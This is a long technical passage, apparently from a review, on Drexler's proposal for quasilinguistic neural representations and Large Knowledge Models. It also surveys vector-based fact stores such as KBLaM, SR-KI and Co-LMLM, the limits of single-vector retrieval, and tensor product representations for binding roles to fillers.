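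It is less clear where the nodes of a long text would come from. A commenter on *QNR Prospects* (2022), a review by one of the full report's few public readers, could not see how a system would automatically produce a graph for a Wikipedia article. The reviewer replied that there would probably be several models of the same text. People might guide the construction of some, while training might shape others to answer questions such as what an author believes about a topic. The reviewer added that Drexler's rules for combining parts are much more general than those for ordinary syntax trees, but admitted to seeing no clear answer to this kind of confusion.

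The loss formula also doesn't reward a sensible graph. A single vector can hold well over a thousand tokens, so an encoder could pack the whole sentence into one node and fill the others with noise. The decoder would still reproduce the text perfectly, but the graph would be useless to anyone reading it. To prevent this, Drexler relies on inductive bias, the tendency of a network's design to favor some solutions over others that fit the training data equally well. He expects the graph format to favor separate parts with distinct meanings, and suggests that developers could strengthen this tendency through training. For example, they might make the embeddings small enough that no node could hold a sentence. But very small embeddings would also lose the fine detail that distinguishes a QNR from a database.

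Another proposal is to train the system to fill in missing meanings. BERT and similar models learn by predicting words hidden in a text. A QNR system would predict embeddings hidden in a graph. For example, given that a small daily dose of aspirin thins the blood, it might have to fill in which enzyme the drug disables in platelets. A model that predicts words has to divide its probability among "blocks", "inhibits" and "disables", even when the choice makes no difference. If those words have nearly the same embedding, a model that predicts embeddings does not have to choose between them, and more of its training can go into inference.

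Training on this task alone could fail if the system also learned the embeddings it had to predict, because it could give everything the same embedding and always predict correctly. Training it at the same time to turn graphs back into text would prevent this, because the decoder needs different embeddings for different meanings.

Researchers have since built a version of the fill-in-the-blank task. *GraphMERT* (2025), a method for extracting knowledge graphs from text, attaches facts to the words of a passage as extra nodes called leaves. A leaf on "aspirin" might name an enzyme that the drug inhibits. During training, the method hides stretches of the text, leaves or both, and the network has to restore them. Its loss is

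L = L(text) + μ L(leaves)

with μ, the weight on the leaves, set to 1. The method hides a whole leaf at a time, because the meaning of a relation appears only in the complete expression. If it hid one word of "enzyme in platelets", the network could often guess the word from its neighbors without using the fact. GraphMERT also learns embeddings for the relations. Its leaves still consist of ordinary tokens, however, so the network predicts words about meanings, whereas Drexler's task calls for predicting learned embeddings.

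### Merging descriptions that nearly match

A collection of knowledge is more useful if the system can combine information from different sources. Logic programs do this by unification, which looks for values of variables that make two expressions identical. For example, "aspirin inhibits X" and "Y inhibits COX-1" unify if X is COX-1 and Y is aspirin. But "aspirin inhibits X" and "acetylsalicylic acid inhibits COX-1" do not unify, because "aspirin" and "acetylsalicylic acid" are different symbols, even though they name the same substance.

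Soft unification relaxes both parts of this procedure. Drexler would replace exact equality with similarity between embeddings, so the two names for aspirin could match. He would also replace a variable, which can stand for anything, with a partial description that further information can refine. An unknown X could start as "some enzyme in platelets" and later narrow to COX-1.

Drexler says the descriptions form a "soft semantic lattice". In a lattice, any two descriptions have a most general description that satisfies both and a most specific description that covers both. For example, if one source reports an IC50 between 2 and 5 micromolar and another reports one between 3 and 10, the range that satisfies both is 3 to 5, and the range that covers both is 2 to 10. If the second source instead reports 20 to 40, no value satisfies both and strict unification fails. A soft version could return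 a measure of how badly the sources disagree, which would help someone find errors.

But networks also give similar embeddings to different things that take part in similar facts. Suppose the embeddings for "aspirin" and "acetylsalicylic acid" have a similarity of 0.95, and those for COX-1 and COX-2 have a similarity of 0.93. A system that merges anything above 0.9 will recognize the drug under both names, but it will also combine the two enzymes and lose the comparison between them. A threshold of 0.94 would fix this example, but some other pair of distinct things will be closer than some pair of synonyms. Strict logic misses the synonym, but it merges distinct things only if someone has entered the wrong name.

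The graph can help keep distinct nodes separate, since a node that appears as "stronger" in a comparison should not merge with the one that appears as "weaker". Drexler reasonably claims that soft unification lets a system both recognize patterns and combine information, but the system would also need to learn which differences matter.

### Shared stores

Drexler wants systems to write QNRs into large stores that other systems can consult. He points out that large language models had memorized details such as the first 824 digits of pi, and finds it implausible that gradient descent on a huge network is the best way to record them. In his scheme, networks would keep common sense and frequently used skills in their weights and look up detailed knowledge in the external stores.

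The system would find entries by similarity search, using embeddings as keys. This was already practical at large scale in 2021, when Alibaba's Taobao shopping service was searching about a billion items in a space of 160 dimensions. The volume of text did not seem prohibitive either. GPT-3, OpenAI's largest language model at the time, had trained on about 300 billion words, while Google's translation service was processing more than 30 trillion words a year, a hundred times as many. Translating text into QNRs might take much more computation per word than translating it into French, so the comparison shows only that companies could already run neural networks over that amount of text.

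Later research found limits to searching with one vector per item. *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval* presents a proof of such limits and LIMIT, a data set of very simple queries on which even the best embedding models failed. *Scaling Laws for Embedding Dimension in Information Retrieval* (2026) varies the number of dimensions, including beyond the size of the network's internal vectors, and derives formulas that predict search performance. A QNR store could reduce its dependence on a single vector by indexing each node separately and following links from the nodes it finds, but this would require a much larger index.

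### What "strictly more expressive" establishes

Drexler argues that QNRs can be "strictly more expressive" than natural language. Embeddings can represent all the words in a language, and directed graphs can represent the syntax of any sentence, but both can also represent things other than words and syntax.

The first half of this claim is easy to check, because giving each word its own vector and copying each sentence's syntax tree gives every sentence a different QNR. For the second half, Drexler gives the example of a network trained on faces, whose embeddings typically have around 100 dimensions. Moving through the space in small steps produces a grid of faces that change gradually, and the differences between neighbors would be difficult to describe in words. His example of a graph that goes beyond syntax is a map of which proteins interact in yeast cells, with an embedding for each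 protein.

The argument works well for comparing one node with one word, or one graph with one sentence of similar size. It is less convincing for texts of unlimited length, because computers store embeddings with a limited number of digits, and a text can list them all. At 17 bits per token, fewer than 3,900 tokens could spell out a 65,536-bit vector exactly, though people would understand neither the text nor the vector. The potential advantage of QNRs over language is therefore that they can express a distinction compactly, in a form that a network can use directly, rather than that they can encode things language cannot.

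Drexler separates the strict claim from a stronger one, that QNRs can greatly outperform natural language in practice, and says that the stronger claim needs a much wider discussion. His essay *LLMs and Beyond* (2025) adds that more than 10²⁰ vectors fit into 4,096 dimensions with no two having a cosine similarity above 0.15. These vectors could serve as distinct codes, but their number does not show that gradient descent will assign them usefully. The packed vectors in Tarasov and colleagues' experiments held far more text than any word does, but the model could do little with them except reproduce the text.

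The claim also implies a limit on readability. If an embedding expresses a distinction that words lack, a short translation into words will lose it. Some of it may be recoverable in another medium. People can't read a face embedding, for example, but they can look at the face that a network draws from it. An embedding of a legal principle or a biological mechanism has no such picture, so a reader would need long explanations, examples or experiments to recover what the translation lost.

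### What people could read and correct

Drexler does not promise that QNRs will be readable, and his 2022 post describes several possible degrees of readability. Some QNRs might follow the meanings of ordinary sentences closely, and people could read them through an imperfect translation. Others might be about something that a person could explain at least in outline, perhaps with a diagram or demonstration. In what he calls the worst plausible case, a reader could recognize the topic ("stars, not molecules; humans, not trees") but little of the content.

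In the worst case, a reader could tell that the graph for the aspirin fact concerns a drug and two enzymes, but not what claim it encodes about them. The reader could then find every entry on aspirin, and perhaps delete them all, but could not tell if an entry had the comparison backwards.

A graph that only looked readable could be worse still. Its links might show that aspirin inhibits COX-1 more strongly, while the embedding for "aspirin" also encoded the direction of the comparison. If a person swapped the two links and the decoder relied on the embedding, the system would keep giving its old answer. The only way to expose this would be to predict how an edit should change the answer and then make the edit, because the graph would look correct both before and after.

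The case for alignment depends on avoiding these outcomes. One aim of alignment is value learning, in which a system learns what people care about. Drexler suggests building models of human values from history, fiction, court records and philosophy, with their ambiguities and disagreements left in. A system could learn to predict what reactions people would report to a described action. He acknowledges that what people say can differ from what they think, and from what they would think after reflection.

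Another aim is corrigibility, which means that a system lets people correct it without resisting. If each fact or rule has its own interpretable entry in an external store, changing a system's knowledge could be like editing a list of statements. One correction could reach every system that consults the entry, without retraining those systems or altering their rewards. But Drexler also allows networks to absorb parts of a store into their weights for frequent use. Editing the store would not change those copies, so a correction would reach the system fully only after retraining.

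*QNR Prospects* offers a rough argument that external stores would remain manageable as they grew. The reviewer expects the difficulty of finding a particular belief in a large network's weights to rise roughly in proportion to the knowledge stored there. In a QNR store, the difficulty of understanding one concept might rise at most with the logarithm of the number of concepts. By these estimates, going from a million concepts to a billion would make finding a belief in the weights about a thousand times harder, and understanding a concept in the store about one and a half times harder. Both estimates are guesses, and the one for QNR stores assumes that each embedding has a meaning that can be understood separately.

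### A definition of a QNR

Readers of the 2022 post raised several objections in the comments. One asked for a brief mathematical definition and said they could not see how Drexler had defined a syntax over embeddings that generalizes both formal logic and natural language.

A QNR can be partly defined as (V, E, f, g), where V is a set of nodes, E is a set of directed links between them, f assigns a vector to each node, and g assigns a vector to each link that has one. This definition doesn't specify which graphs are well formed, what makes a graph true, or which graphs follow from which. For example, formal logic has a rule for how "not" changes the truth of the formula after it. A QNR could have a node for "not", but the network that reads the graph would have to learn the node's effect, because (V, E, f, g) doesn't determine it.

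Drexler's definition requires "quasilinguistic semantics", so whether a graph qualifies depends on how a system uses it. This requirement matters because many graphs of vectors are not much like a language. *Neural Hardware for the Language of Thought* (2025), a philosophical reply to Quilty-Dunn and colleagues, among others, sets a minimum standard for language-like representations. They must have parts that act as subjects and predicates, those parts must combine into simple sentences, and simple sentences must combine into complex ones. Discrete parts are not enough, since pictograms also have them. The aspirin graph could meet the first two requirements, and it would meet the third if it could serve as the "if" part of a larger graph. A map of protein interactions has nodes and links but no obvious way to build complex sentences.

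Drexler acknowledges that no sharp boundary separates QNRs from the graphs and vectors already in use, and sees this as a strength because it suggests that the idea is practical. The lack of a boundary also makes the idea harder to test, because supporters can count a loose combination of graphs and vectors as a QNR if it succeeds and blame its poor semantics if it fails. After reading parts of the full report, the commenter who had asked about Wikipedia still could not define a QNR crisply or think of enough examples to infer the rest.

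### Meanings that drift

Another commenter observed that neither the post nor the short summary discusses drift. Words change their meanings as knowledge grows, and experiments on mice have found that patterns of brain activity shift too. Embeddings that one network writes to a shared store have to remain intelligible to networks trained later.

The toy vectors from earlier illustrate the problem. Aspirin was (1.0, 0.2) and COX-1 was (0.5, 0.5), and the score for "aspirin inhibits COX-1" was 0.6. Suppose a new version of the network learns the same facts but rotates the whole space by 90 degrees. Aspirin becomes (−0.2, 1.0) and COX-1 becomes (−0.5, 0.5), and their score is still 0.6. But if a store contains the old vector for aspirin and the new one for COX-1, the score is 1.0 × (−0.5) + 0.2 × 0.5 = −0.4. The old and new vectors for aspirin have a similarity of zero, even though they represent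 the same drug.

Engineers could reverse a rotation like this with a formula, or recompute the whole store from the original texts whenever the encoder changed. They could also freeze the encoder, but then they could not use a better one. None of these measures fully deals with a network that learns a new distinction. If an old network had one embedding for "COX" and a new one has separate embeddings for COX-1 and COX-2, no formula can recover which enzyme an old entry referred to.

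*QNR Prospects* raises a related concern, that QNRs seem to require a standard space of meanings. The reviewer had hoped that Wikipedia could give each article a stable neural representation and let volunteers add concepts one at a time. After some research, the reviewer concluded that this approach would produce worse results and that the work would need more central management. In *LLMs and Beyond*, Drexler writes of "shared and translatable" spaces and points to the hypothesis that different networks come to represent the world in similar ways. If that is right, translation between versions should be feasible, but a small translation error could still change a fact such as the ratio of eight or nine.

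### Where the unreadable computation goes

A third commenter questioned whether a readable format would make a whole system more understandable. The commenter argued that a learning system, if left to itself, would probably represent the world in a loosely hierarchical way that no simple graph can capture, with complicated operations connecting the parts. If developers require the system to use simple graphs of understandable pieces and it still performs just as well, the complicated processing has probably moved into whatever part they left unconstrained, because it was useful before. The commenter called this "conservation of computation" and expected the problem to get worse as learning algorithms became better at finding useful solutions. On this view, a QNR could still give people a broad picture of what a system knows, but not detailed guarantees about it.

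Drexler replied that he didn't understand the phrase, but agreed that the distribution of computation, information and capacity affects where knowledge ends up. He objected to picturing a single agent with a single search algorithm. In his view, many systems would carry out different tasks, and a system can drive well without deep knowledge of quantum physics. Developers could give each system enough resources for its task but not orders of magnitude more, and the system could pass difficult problems to a cloud service. The shared store would hold most of what people and AI systems know. He accepted that systems would still use opaque networks to act skillfully and converse fluently, and said these networks would complement the store.

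This is a good answer for facts. A network too small to memorize pharmacology has to look up aspirin's IC50, and developers can check that it does by changing the entry. The answer is less convincing for reasoning. Interpreting a graph, judging which sources to trust and deciding what follows from them may all require a large network, and so may the cloud service that handles difficult problems. The answer also assumes that developers will choose small systems, but they may not if large ones work better.

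The store itself also has a lot of unconstrained capacity. In the aspirin graph, each of the 30 possible links is either present or absent, so the links carry at most 30 bits, plus a few more for their kinds. The six embeddings, at 65,536 bits each, can hold 393,216 bits. Almost all the capacity is therefore in the embeddings, which people can't read, although a network would use only a fraction of that capacity.

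Drexler mentions a technique that could reduce this imbalance, though he offers it as a way to save space. Each node could refer by number to an entry in a fixed vocabulary of embeddings. With about a million entries, each node would carry 20 bits, and the six nodes would carry 120. People could then study each entry once and rely on its meaning wherever it appeared. The graphs would be less expressive, however, because even a million embeddings, a large vocabulary compared with that of English, could not represent every degree between "slightly" and "far".

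### Large Knowledge Models

Drexler returned to the idea in *Large Knowledge Models* (2025), an essay first published that March in his newsletter, *AI Prospects*. By then many language models used retrieval-augmented generation, which fetches relevant passages from an outside collection and adds them to the model's prompt. Drexler regards this as useful but crude, because the model has to reconstruct each passage's meaning every time, without the surrounding context. A Large Knowledge Model would instead store knowledge permanently as vectors, and a language model would retrieve bundles of embeddings that it could take in directly.

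Each bundle would be a separate item of data with links to its sources. Developers could add, remove or update a bundle without retraining the language model. The system would compare bundles, filter out errors and store new conclusions with the reasoning behind them. It would give weight to consilience, the agreement of evidence from independent sources. Drexler stresses that such a store would model what people claim to know, including where a claim came from and any controversy about it.

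He also argues that repeatedly writing knowledge down as text degrades it. For example, one author might report that aspirin inhibits one enzyme eight or nine times more strongly than another, a second might write only "more strongly", and a third might write only that aspirin inhibits both enzymes. All three statements are true, but a reader can't recover the measurement from the third. In principle, vectors could preserve this detail through many rounds of combination. Whether they would in practice depends on how much error each round adds, and a person would find errors in a vector harder to notice than a missing number in a sentence.

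*LLMs and Beyond* gives the graph a smaller role than it had in 2021. A bundle is a set of embeddings, and Drexler does not specify a syntax within it. The essay presents graph databases as a complement that is better at recording large numbers of named things and relationships. A graph node could point to a bundle, and a bundle could cite a graph node or another bundle. For the aspirin fact, a person could see which studies a bundle drew on and which enzymes it concerned, but the comparison itself might be somewhere in the vectors. Readability would come mostly from tracing claims to their sources, which a reader could do without learning what the claims are.

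Drexler's claim about expressiveness also became stronger. In 2021 he compared embeddings with words, and graphs with syntax. In *Large Knowledge Models* he writes that embeddings are "strictly more expressive than text". This later claim is directly open to the objection that a long enough text can spell out any stored vector.

*How and why to read Drexler on AI*, a sympathetic guide to his work, lists the proposal's effect on transparency as an open question. Language models often write out their reasoning in words before answering, and people can inspect those words even if they don't always reflect the model's reasoning faithfully. Moving knowledge and reasoning into vectors could remove that opportunity. The guide also leaves open how far Drexler is right about Large Knowledge Models.

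Many of the proposal's components exist. Companies run large vector databases and graph databases, and researchers have built fact stores that a language model reads as vectors. Drexler cites models that predict sentence vectors and models that reason without words as recent progress toward his goal. One commenter on the 2022 post thought the proposal resembled OpenCog Hyperon, a framework for general AI led by the researcher Ben Goertzel.

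The complete system remains a proposal. In 2022, *QNR Prospects* reported no known implementation and raised the possibility that companies were keeping theirs secret. It suggested that a toy version would take only a couple of months to build, but would mainly reveal gaps in understanding. In 2025, Drexler still described Large Knowledge Models as prospective. No one appears to have published a system that translates a large body of text into graphs of learned embeddings, merges what different sources contribute, and lets people correct the result. So there are no measurements of how often the system's soft unification would confuse similar things, or of whether a person could predict the effect of changing an embedding.

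## Fact stores that a language model reads as vectors

Microsoft's KBLaM (Knowledge Base augmented Language Model) is a working example of one part of Drexler's plan, the external fact store that a model reads as vectors. Each of its vectors comes from a triple that people can read. In *KBLaM*, Wang, Isazawa and colleagues (2024) connected stores of more than 10,000 triples to Llama 3 8B without changing the model's own weights.

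### From triple to answer

A KBLaM triple consists of a name, a property and a value, such as (aspirin; IC50 for COX-1; 3.5 micromolar). The system turns the first two parts into a phrase that identifies the fact, "The IC50 for COX-1 of aspirin", and treats the third part as its content. A ready-made encoder, written f below, converts each phrase into an embedding of 1,536 numbers. Two learned matrices called adapters, A and B, then convert the embeddings into vectors of the kind that Llama uses internally:

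key = A × f("The IC50 for COX-1 of aspirin")

value = B × f("3.5 micromolar")

The adapters produce a separate key and value for each of Llama's 32 layers. In each layer, the pair takes up as much room as one token, however long the phrases were.

Llama already computes a key and a value for every token in its prompt, along with a query, a vector that determines which keys the token responds to. A key's score is the sum of its products with the query, divided by the square root of the number of dimensions. The model then averages the values, giving more weight to those whose keys scored higher. KBLaM includes the stored facts in this average:

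output = [Σ exp(s) × fact value + Σ exp(t) × token value] / [Σ exp(s) + Σ exp(t)]

Here s is the score of a fact and t is the score of a prompt token. The first sum in each bracket covers every fact in the store, and the second covers the prompt so far.

Suppose someone asks for aspirin's IC50 for COX-1, and the store also holds the figure for COX-2. At one token of the question, the scores might be 4 for the COX-1 fact, 2 for the COX-2 fact and 1 for each of two earlier words. The exponentials are 54.6, 7.4, 2.7 and 2.7, so the weights are about 81%, 11%, 4% and 4%. The output is mostly the vector for "3.5 micromolar", with some of the vector for "30 micromolar" mixed in. Later layers process this mixture, and the model writes its answer one token at a time.

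Wang and colleagues trained the adapters on 135,000 triples invented by GPT, one of which describes something called Samosa Sage as "a philosopher pondering the meaning of life". The values had little to do with the names, so Llama could not predict the values without the triples. Each training example combined a question and its answer with 10 to 100 randomly selected triples. Gradient descent adjusted the adapters, and an extra set of matrices for computing queries, to make the correct answer more probable. The adapters thus learned to translate the encoder's embeddings into Llama's vectors, and the translation also works for facts that were not in the training data.

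### Larger stores

Facts in the store do not attend to one another, so KBLaM's computation grows in proportion to the number of facts. In an ordinary prompt, each token attends to all the earlier ones, so the computation grows with the square of the prompt's length. For a 20-token question and 10,000 facts of 20 tokens each, a layer would compute about 20 billion attention scores with an ordinary prompt and about 200,000 with KBLaM. Wang and colleagues could fit only 200 facts into an ordinary prompt before running out of memory.

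The KBLaM paper reports little loss of accuracy up to 10,000 facts, at least for invented facts like those in the training data. KBLaM did worse on triples from the emails of Enron, the bankrupt energy company, though still better than Llama without the facts. Two later teams found a much steeper decline. In *SR-KI*, Yu, Huang and Liu (2025) gave every fact a random code and measured how often the model produced the right code along with its answer. In *AtlasKV*, Huang, Tsang and colleagues (2025) measured how often the right fact from the Enron emails received the most attention. Each team was comparing KBLaM with the team's own improved version of it.

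| Facts in the store | Right code: KBLaM | Right code: SR-KI | Right fact first: KBLaM | Right fact first: AtlasKV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 97% | 98% | 51% | 67% |
| 1,000 | 78% | 95% | 29% | 42% |
| 10,000 | 1% | 78% | 9% | 22% |
| 40,000 | out of memory | 69% | not reported | not reported |

Both teams had a rival design to promote, and Yu and colleagues rebuilt KBLaM on a different language model with facts in Chinese. Still, the attention formula gives a reason to expect a decline as the store grows. If the right fact scores 4 and every other fact scores 0, the right one gets 36% of the attention that goes to a store of 100 facts, 5% with 1,000 facts and about 0.5% with 10,000. KBLaM scales down the contribution of larger stores to keep them from taking too much attention away from the question, but this doesn't change how attention is divided among the facts.

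SR-KI adds a loss term that rewards attention to the correct facts in one chosen layer, then keeps only the 100 facts that receive the most attention. AtlasKV groups similar keys into a hierarchy of three levels. With a billion facts, the model would compare its query with 1,000 broad groups, search within the best 128, then search within the best 64 of the smaller groups inside those, and keep 16 facts. That takes about 193,000 comparisons. AtlasKV ran with a store of a billion triples in less than 20 GB of graphics memory, but its reported retrieval accuracies are for stores of up to 10,000 triples.

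### Missing and contradictory facts

A model with a fact store should also refuse questions that the store can't answer. Wang and colleagues tested this with 100 questions, 20 of which were about facts not in the store. As they added facts, KBLaM refused the unanswerable questions at a steady rate, but it also began to refuse answerable ones. This problem was worse for Llama, which was given the facts in its prompt. But Yu and colleagues found that with more than 1,000 facts in the store, both KBLaM and SR-KI had trouble refusing unanswerable questions.

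Adding, correcting or deleting a triple in the store affects only that triple's vectors and doesn't require retraining the model. Wang and colleagues assembled a new store for each test question. They had kept the invented facts in these stores out of training, so the model must have been using the store. They did not separately test an edit that contradicts something Llama had learned from its original training text.

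In *Facts as Experts*, an earlier Google paper, Verga, Sun and colleagues (2020) gave a model similar to BERT a memory of 1.54 million triples from Wikidata, a public database. When the facts needed to answer a set of trivia questions were missing from both the training text and the memory, the model answered 38.7% correctly. When they added the facts to the memory without retraining, accuracy rose to 48.0%. A model that had access to the facts from the start scored 56.5%.

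Verga and colleagues then replaced the true answers in the model's memory with plausible false ones, which the original training text contradicted. The model gave the new answer to only 30% of the questions. They attributed this to a conflict between the memory and the model's weights, and left the harder problem of deleting knowledge for later work. The same conflict could affect KBLaM. If someone changed aspirin's IC50 in the store from 3.5 to 35 micromolar, a model trained on enough pharmacology text might still answer 3.5.

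### What people can inspect

A person can read KBLaM's source triples and see how much attention each one receives, but can't read the vectors. In Llama's 15th layer, the relevant fact usually gets the most attention, averaged over the layer's parallel attention units (heads), so the top-ranked facts are a reasonable list of probable evidence for an answer. Other layers show no such clear pattern. Wang and colleagues found that vectors in the early layers differ little from one fact to another, and suspect that these work as general instructions for using the store. When they added the store to only one layer in ten, the model never refused a question. Some of the numbers attached to the aspirin fact may therefore not contain information about aspirin.

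Attention to a fact also doesn't prove that the model used it. In Tarasov and colleagues' experiments with packed vectors, blocking attention in the layers where it was strongest made almost no difference. With KBLaM, one can check directly by deleting the top-ranked triple and asking the question again. In a related experiment on their own system, Yu and colleagues put the correct facts into one layer at a time, with random facts in all the others, and found that the 25th layer mattered most.

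The vectors can't record more about a fact than the triple does, because the encoder and adapters always turn the same text into the same vectors. If the triple gives only aspirin's IC50, its vectors will be the same whether or not aspirin's bond to the enzyme is permanent. The vectors do add the encoder's general knowledge of which phrases are similar. When Wang and colleagues reworded the names in their questions, changing "Euler's Edifice" to "Euler's Building", for example, KBLaM found the right fact more often than a standard keyword search did.

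In practice the vectors lose some of the triple's information. One triple gave a project's aim as generating "clean and sustainable energy", and KBLaM's answer replaced "sustainable" with "renewable". A more serious error involved the Enron emails, which listed one of the oil company Unocal's objectives as securing funds from OPIC, a US government agency, for offshore projects. KBLaM gave the plausible but different answer that Unocal wanted to secure offshore oil and gas reserves. Wang and colleagues warn that the method is unsuitable when exact names or numbers matter, which would rule out using it for the aspirin fact.

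*Facts as Experts* was closer to Drexler's idea in this respect. Its model learned a vector for each person, place or thing from about 30 million passages of Wikipedia, and used the same vector wherever that item occurred in the memory. It made each key by joining a subject's vector to a relation's vector and applying a learned matrix. The keys therefore had reusable parts, whereas KBLaM's encoder processes each phrase as a whole. An item's vector could also hold information that no triple states, such as how closely aspirin resembles ibuprofen. But it might also still hold a fact that had been deleted from the memory, and no one could see it there.

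### Storing the answers as text

One way to avoid losing a fact's wording is to use vectors to find the fact but store its content as ordinary text. Feldman, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Co-LMLM*, trained small language models to do this from the start. When the model needs a fact, it produces a special marker. The system uses the activation at the marker as a query, finds the closest key in the store, and inserts the text filed under that key. The model then continues writing with that text in its context.

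The model trains on documents in which other networks have marked the facts. The loss leaves out the marked words, so training does little to make the model memorize them. A second loss term pulls each query toward the embedding of a question that the fact answers, and away from those of other questions. After training, the researchers run the model over the documents again and save its activation at each marker as a key. This produced 240 million entries from Wikipedia, and 2.2 billion with web pages added.

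With the Wikipedia store, a Co-LMLM model with 360 million weights answered 21.7% of the questions in SimpleQA Verified, a set of difficult factual questions. Without the store, it answered 0.5%. An ordinary model of the same size, trained on the same text, answered 1.3%. On an easier test that involved completing factual statements, the Co-LMLM model scored 54.5% with the store and 33.3% without it, so its weights had kept some facts. In a standard test of forgetting, deleting entries from the store made the model's results on those facts statistically indistinguishable from those of a model that had never learned them, without harming its other abilities.

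Co-LMLM also provides some evidence that vectors can express more than a short text. Feldman and colleagues built a version that wrote its queries as plain English questions, and it did worse than the version with vector queries. An activation can reflect the whole passage so far, but a short question leaves out most of it.

An entry for aspirin would contain the exact words "3.5 micromolar" and a link to the document they came from. Anyone could correct the number, but people couldn't read the key, which determines which questions the entry answers. If the system had filed the number under the wrong enzyme, an editor would have to supply a corrected passage and have the model compute a new key. Most of the model's errors on questions about obscure subjects came from fetching the wrong entry. It rarely misused a fact once it had the right text.

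### What one vector cannot find

All these stores find facts by comparing a query vector with key vectors, so the limits of single-vector search apply to them too. To derive a limit in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, Orion Weller and colleagues consider n items whose vectors have length 1 and d dimensions. They require that, for every possible set of k items, some query scores all k above all the others by a gap of at least 2γ. They prove that this is possible only if

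d ≥ ln C(n, k) / ln(1 + 1/γ)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The proof shows that queries for two different sets must be at least 2γ apart. Balls of radius γ around the queries therefore can't overlap, yet they all have to fit inside one ball of radius 1 + γ. In d dimensions, there is room for at most (1 + 1/γ)^d of them.

Weller and colleagues consider γ = 0.1 typical. At that value, returning any single fact from a store of a billion requires at least 9 dimensions. Returning any 100 items out of a million requires at least 425, and returning any 1,000 out of ten million requires at least 4,257, more than the 4,096 of the largest embeddings in common use. The limit therefore matters for questions with long lists of answers, such as "which drugs inhibit COX-1 more strongly than COX-2?" It doesn't explain why KBLaM failed to find single facts among 10,000, which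 requires a minimum of only 4 dimensions. SR-KI did far better on stores of that size with different training and selection, which suggests that KBLaM's difficulty came from its training and selection.

In practice, vectors need more dimensions than these minimums. When Weller and colleagues adjusted the vectors directly to fit the correct answers, the vectors needed more than 18 dimensions to return every pair from 100 items, although the formula gives a minimum of 4. LIMIT, their test of real embedding models, has 50,000 short documents about what people like. Each query asks who likes a particular thing, and two documents are correct. The best model's top 100 results contained barely a fifth of the correct documents. Even in a version with 46 documents, the best model's top two results contained less than 60% of the correct ones. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which read all 46 documents as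 text, answered all 1,000 queries correctly.

But LIMIT is weak evidence that embeddings have too few dimensions. Vectors fitted directly to the answers solved the 46-document version with 12 dimensions, while trained models with up to 4,096 failed. *Retrieval Needs Multivectors* (2026) points out that the proof does not show that LIMIT itself needs a large dimension. On realistic tests too, *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard* (2026) reports that search models often perform far below what the arrangement of the document vectors would allow. *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?* (2026) mathematically analyzes the gap between right and wrong items and concludes that the best performance does not require a high dimension. On this evidence, larger embeddings alone would not fix a large fact store, and better training might help more.

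Keyword search solved the original LIMIT almost perfectly, because each document contained the exact word in the query. When Weller and colleagues replaced the words in the 46-document version with synonyms, keyword search's score fell by 89%, compared with 39% for one of the embedding models. If a store keeps its source triples, an ordinary database query can also handle questions with long lists of answers, by going through every drug and comparing the two IC50 values exactly. *Knowledge Capsules* (2026) combines the approaches by following links in a graph to select triples, then giving them to the language model as both vectors and text.

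## Roles and fillers inside trained language models

In KBLaM, people divide each fact into a name, a property and a value before the network processes it. An ordinary language model gets only text, and its design reserves no place for the subject of a sentence, yet it has to keep track of who did what to whom. Researchers can compare a trained model's activations with a code that has explicit parts and positions, to test whether training produces such a structure anyway and whether people can edit it.

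### The binding problem

Many methods for studying activations assume the linear representation hypothesis. Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, write one version of it as

h = c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ

where h is an activation and each c is the vector for one concept that the activation encodes. The hypothesis has supported a lot of successful work. In a well-known experiment that McCoy and colleagues cite, researchers found a component for the Golden Gate Bridge in a language model, and the model fixated on the bridge when they strengthened it.

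Representing a sentence as the sum of its word vectors loses the word order. If cats = (1, 2) and dogs = (3, 1), then "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" both sum to (4, 3), leaving out the verb, which adds the same vector to each. Adding a vector for "subject" and another for "object" would not help, because both sentences have a subject and an object. The representation has to attach each noun to its role. Cognitive scientists call this the binding problem, and it arises wherever arrangement matters. For example, 4 − 7 differs from 7 − 4, and "if P, then Q" differs from "if Q, then P".

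One solution is to treat cats-as-subject as a separate concept, with a vector unrelated to the one for cats-as-object. The two sentences then have different sums. However, a model with 10,000 nouns and 20 grammatical positions would need 200,000 vectors, and nothing it learned about cats as subjects would carry over to cats as objects.

### Multiplying fillers by roles

Smolensky (1987), in *Analysis of Distributed Representation of Constituent Structure in Connectionist Systems*, proposed a different solution, the tensor product representation (TPR). The 1990 journal article *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures* set it out at greater length. A TPR describes a structure as a set of fillers, such as "cats", each in a role, such as subject. Its formula is

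T = f₁ ⊗ r₁ + f₂ ⊗ r₂ + … + fₙ ⊗ rₙ

where each f is the vector for a filler and each r is the vector for its role. The symbol ⊗ stands for the tensor product, which multiplies every number in one vector by every number in the other. The result is a matrix with a row for each number in the filler and a column for each number in the role.

With subject = (1, 0) and object = (0, 1), the two sentences come out differently:

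| | First row | Second row |
|---|---|---|
| cats ⊗ subject | (1, 0) | (2, 0) |
| dogs ⊗ object | (0, 3) | (0, 1) |
| Sum: "cats chase dogs" | (1, 3) | (2, 1) |
| "dogs chase cats" | (3, 1) | (1, 2) |

Multiplying the first sentence's matrix by the subject vector gives the sentence's subject. The first row gives 1 × 1 + 3 × 0 = 1 and the second gives 2 × 1 + 1 × 0 = 2, so the result is (1, 2), the vector for cats. Multiplying by the object vector gives (3, 1), the vector for dogs. This step is called unbinding.

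The example is simple because each role has its own column. If the subject vector were (1, 1) instead, the matrix for "cats chase dogs" would have the rows (1, 4) and (2, 3), and multiplying it by the subject vector would give (5, 5), which is neither animal's vector. Unbinding then needs a separate vector whose dot product is 1 with the subject vector and 0 with the object vector. Here that vector is (1, 0), which returns (1, 2) as before. For the object, (−1, 1) returns (3, 1). Such vectors exist as long as no role vector is a weighted sum of the others. Smolensky shows that if the filler vectors meet the same condition, the whole structure can be recovered exactly.

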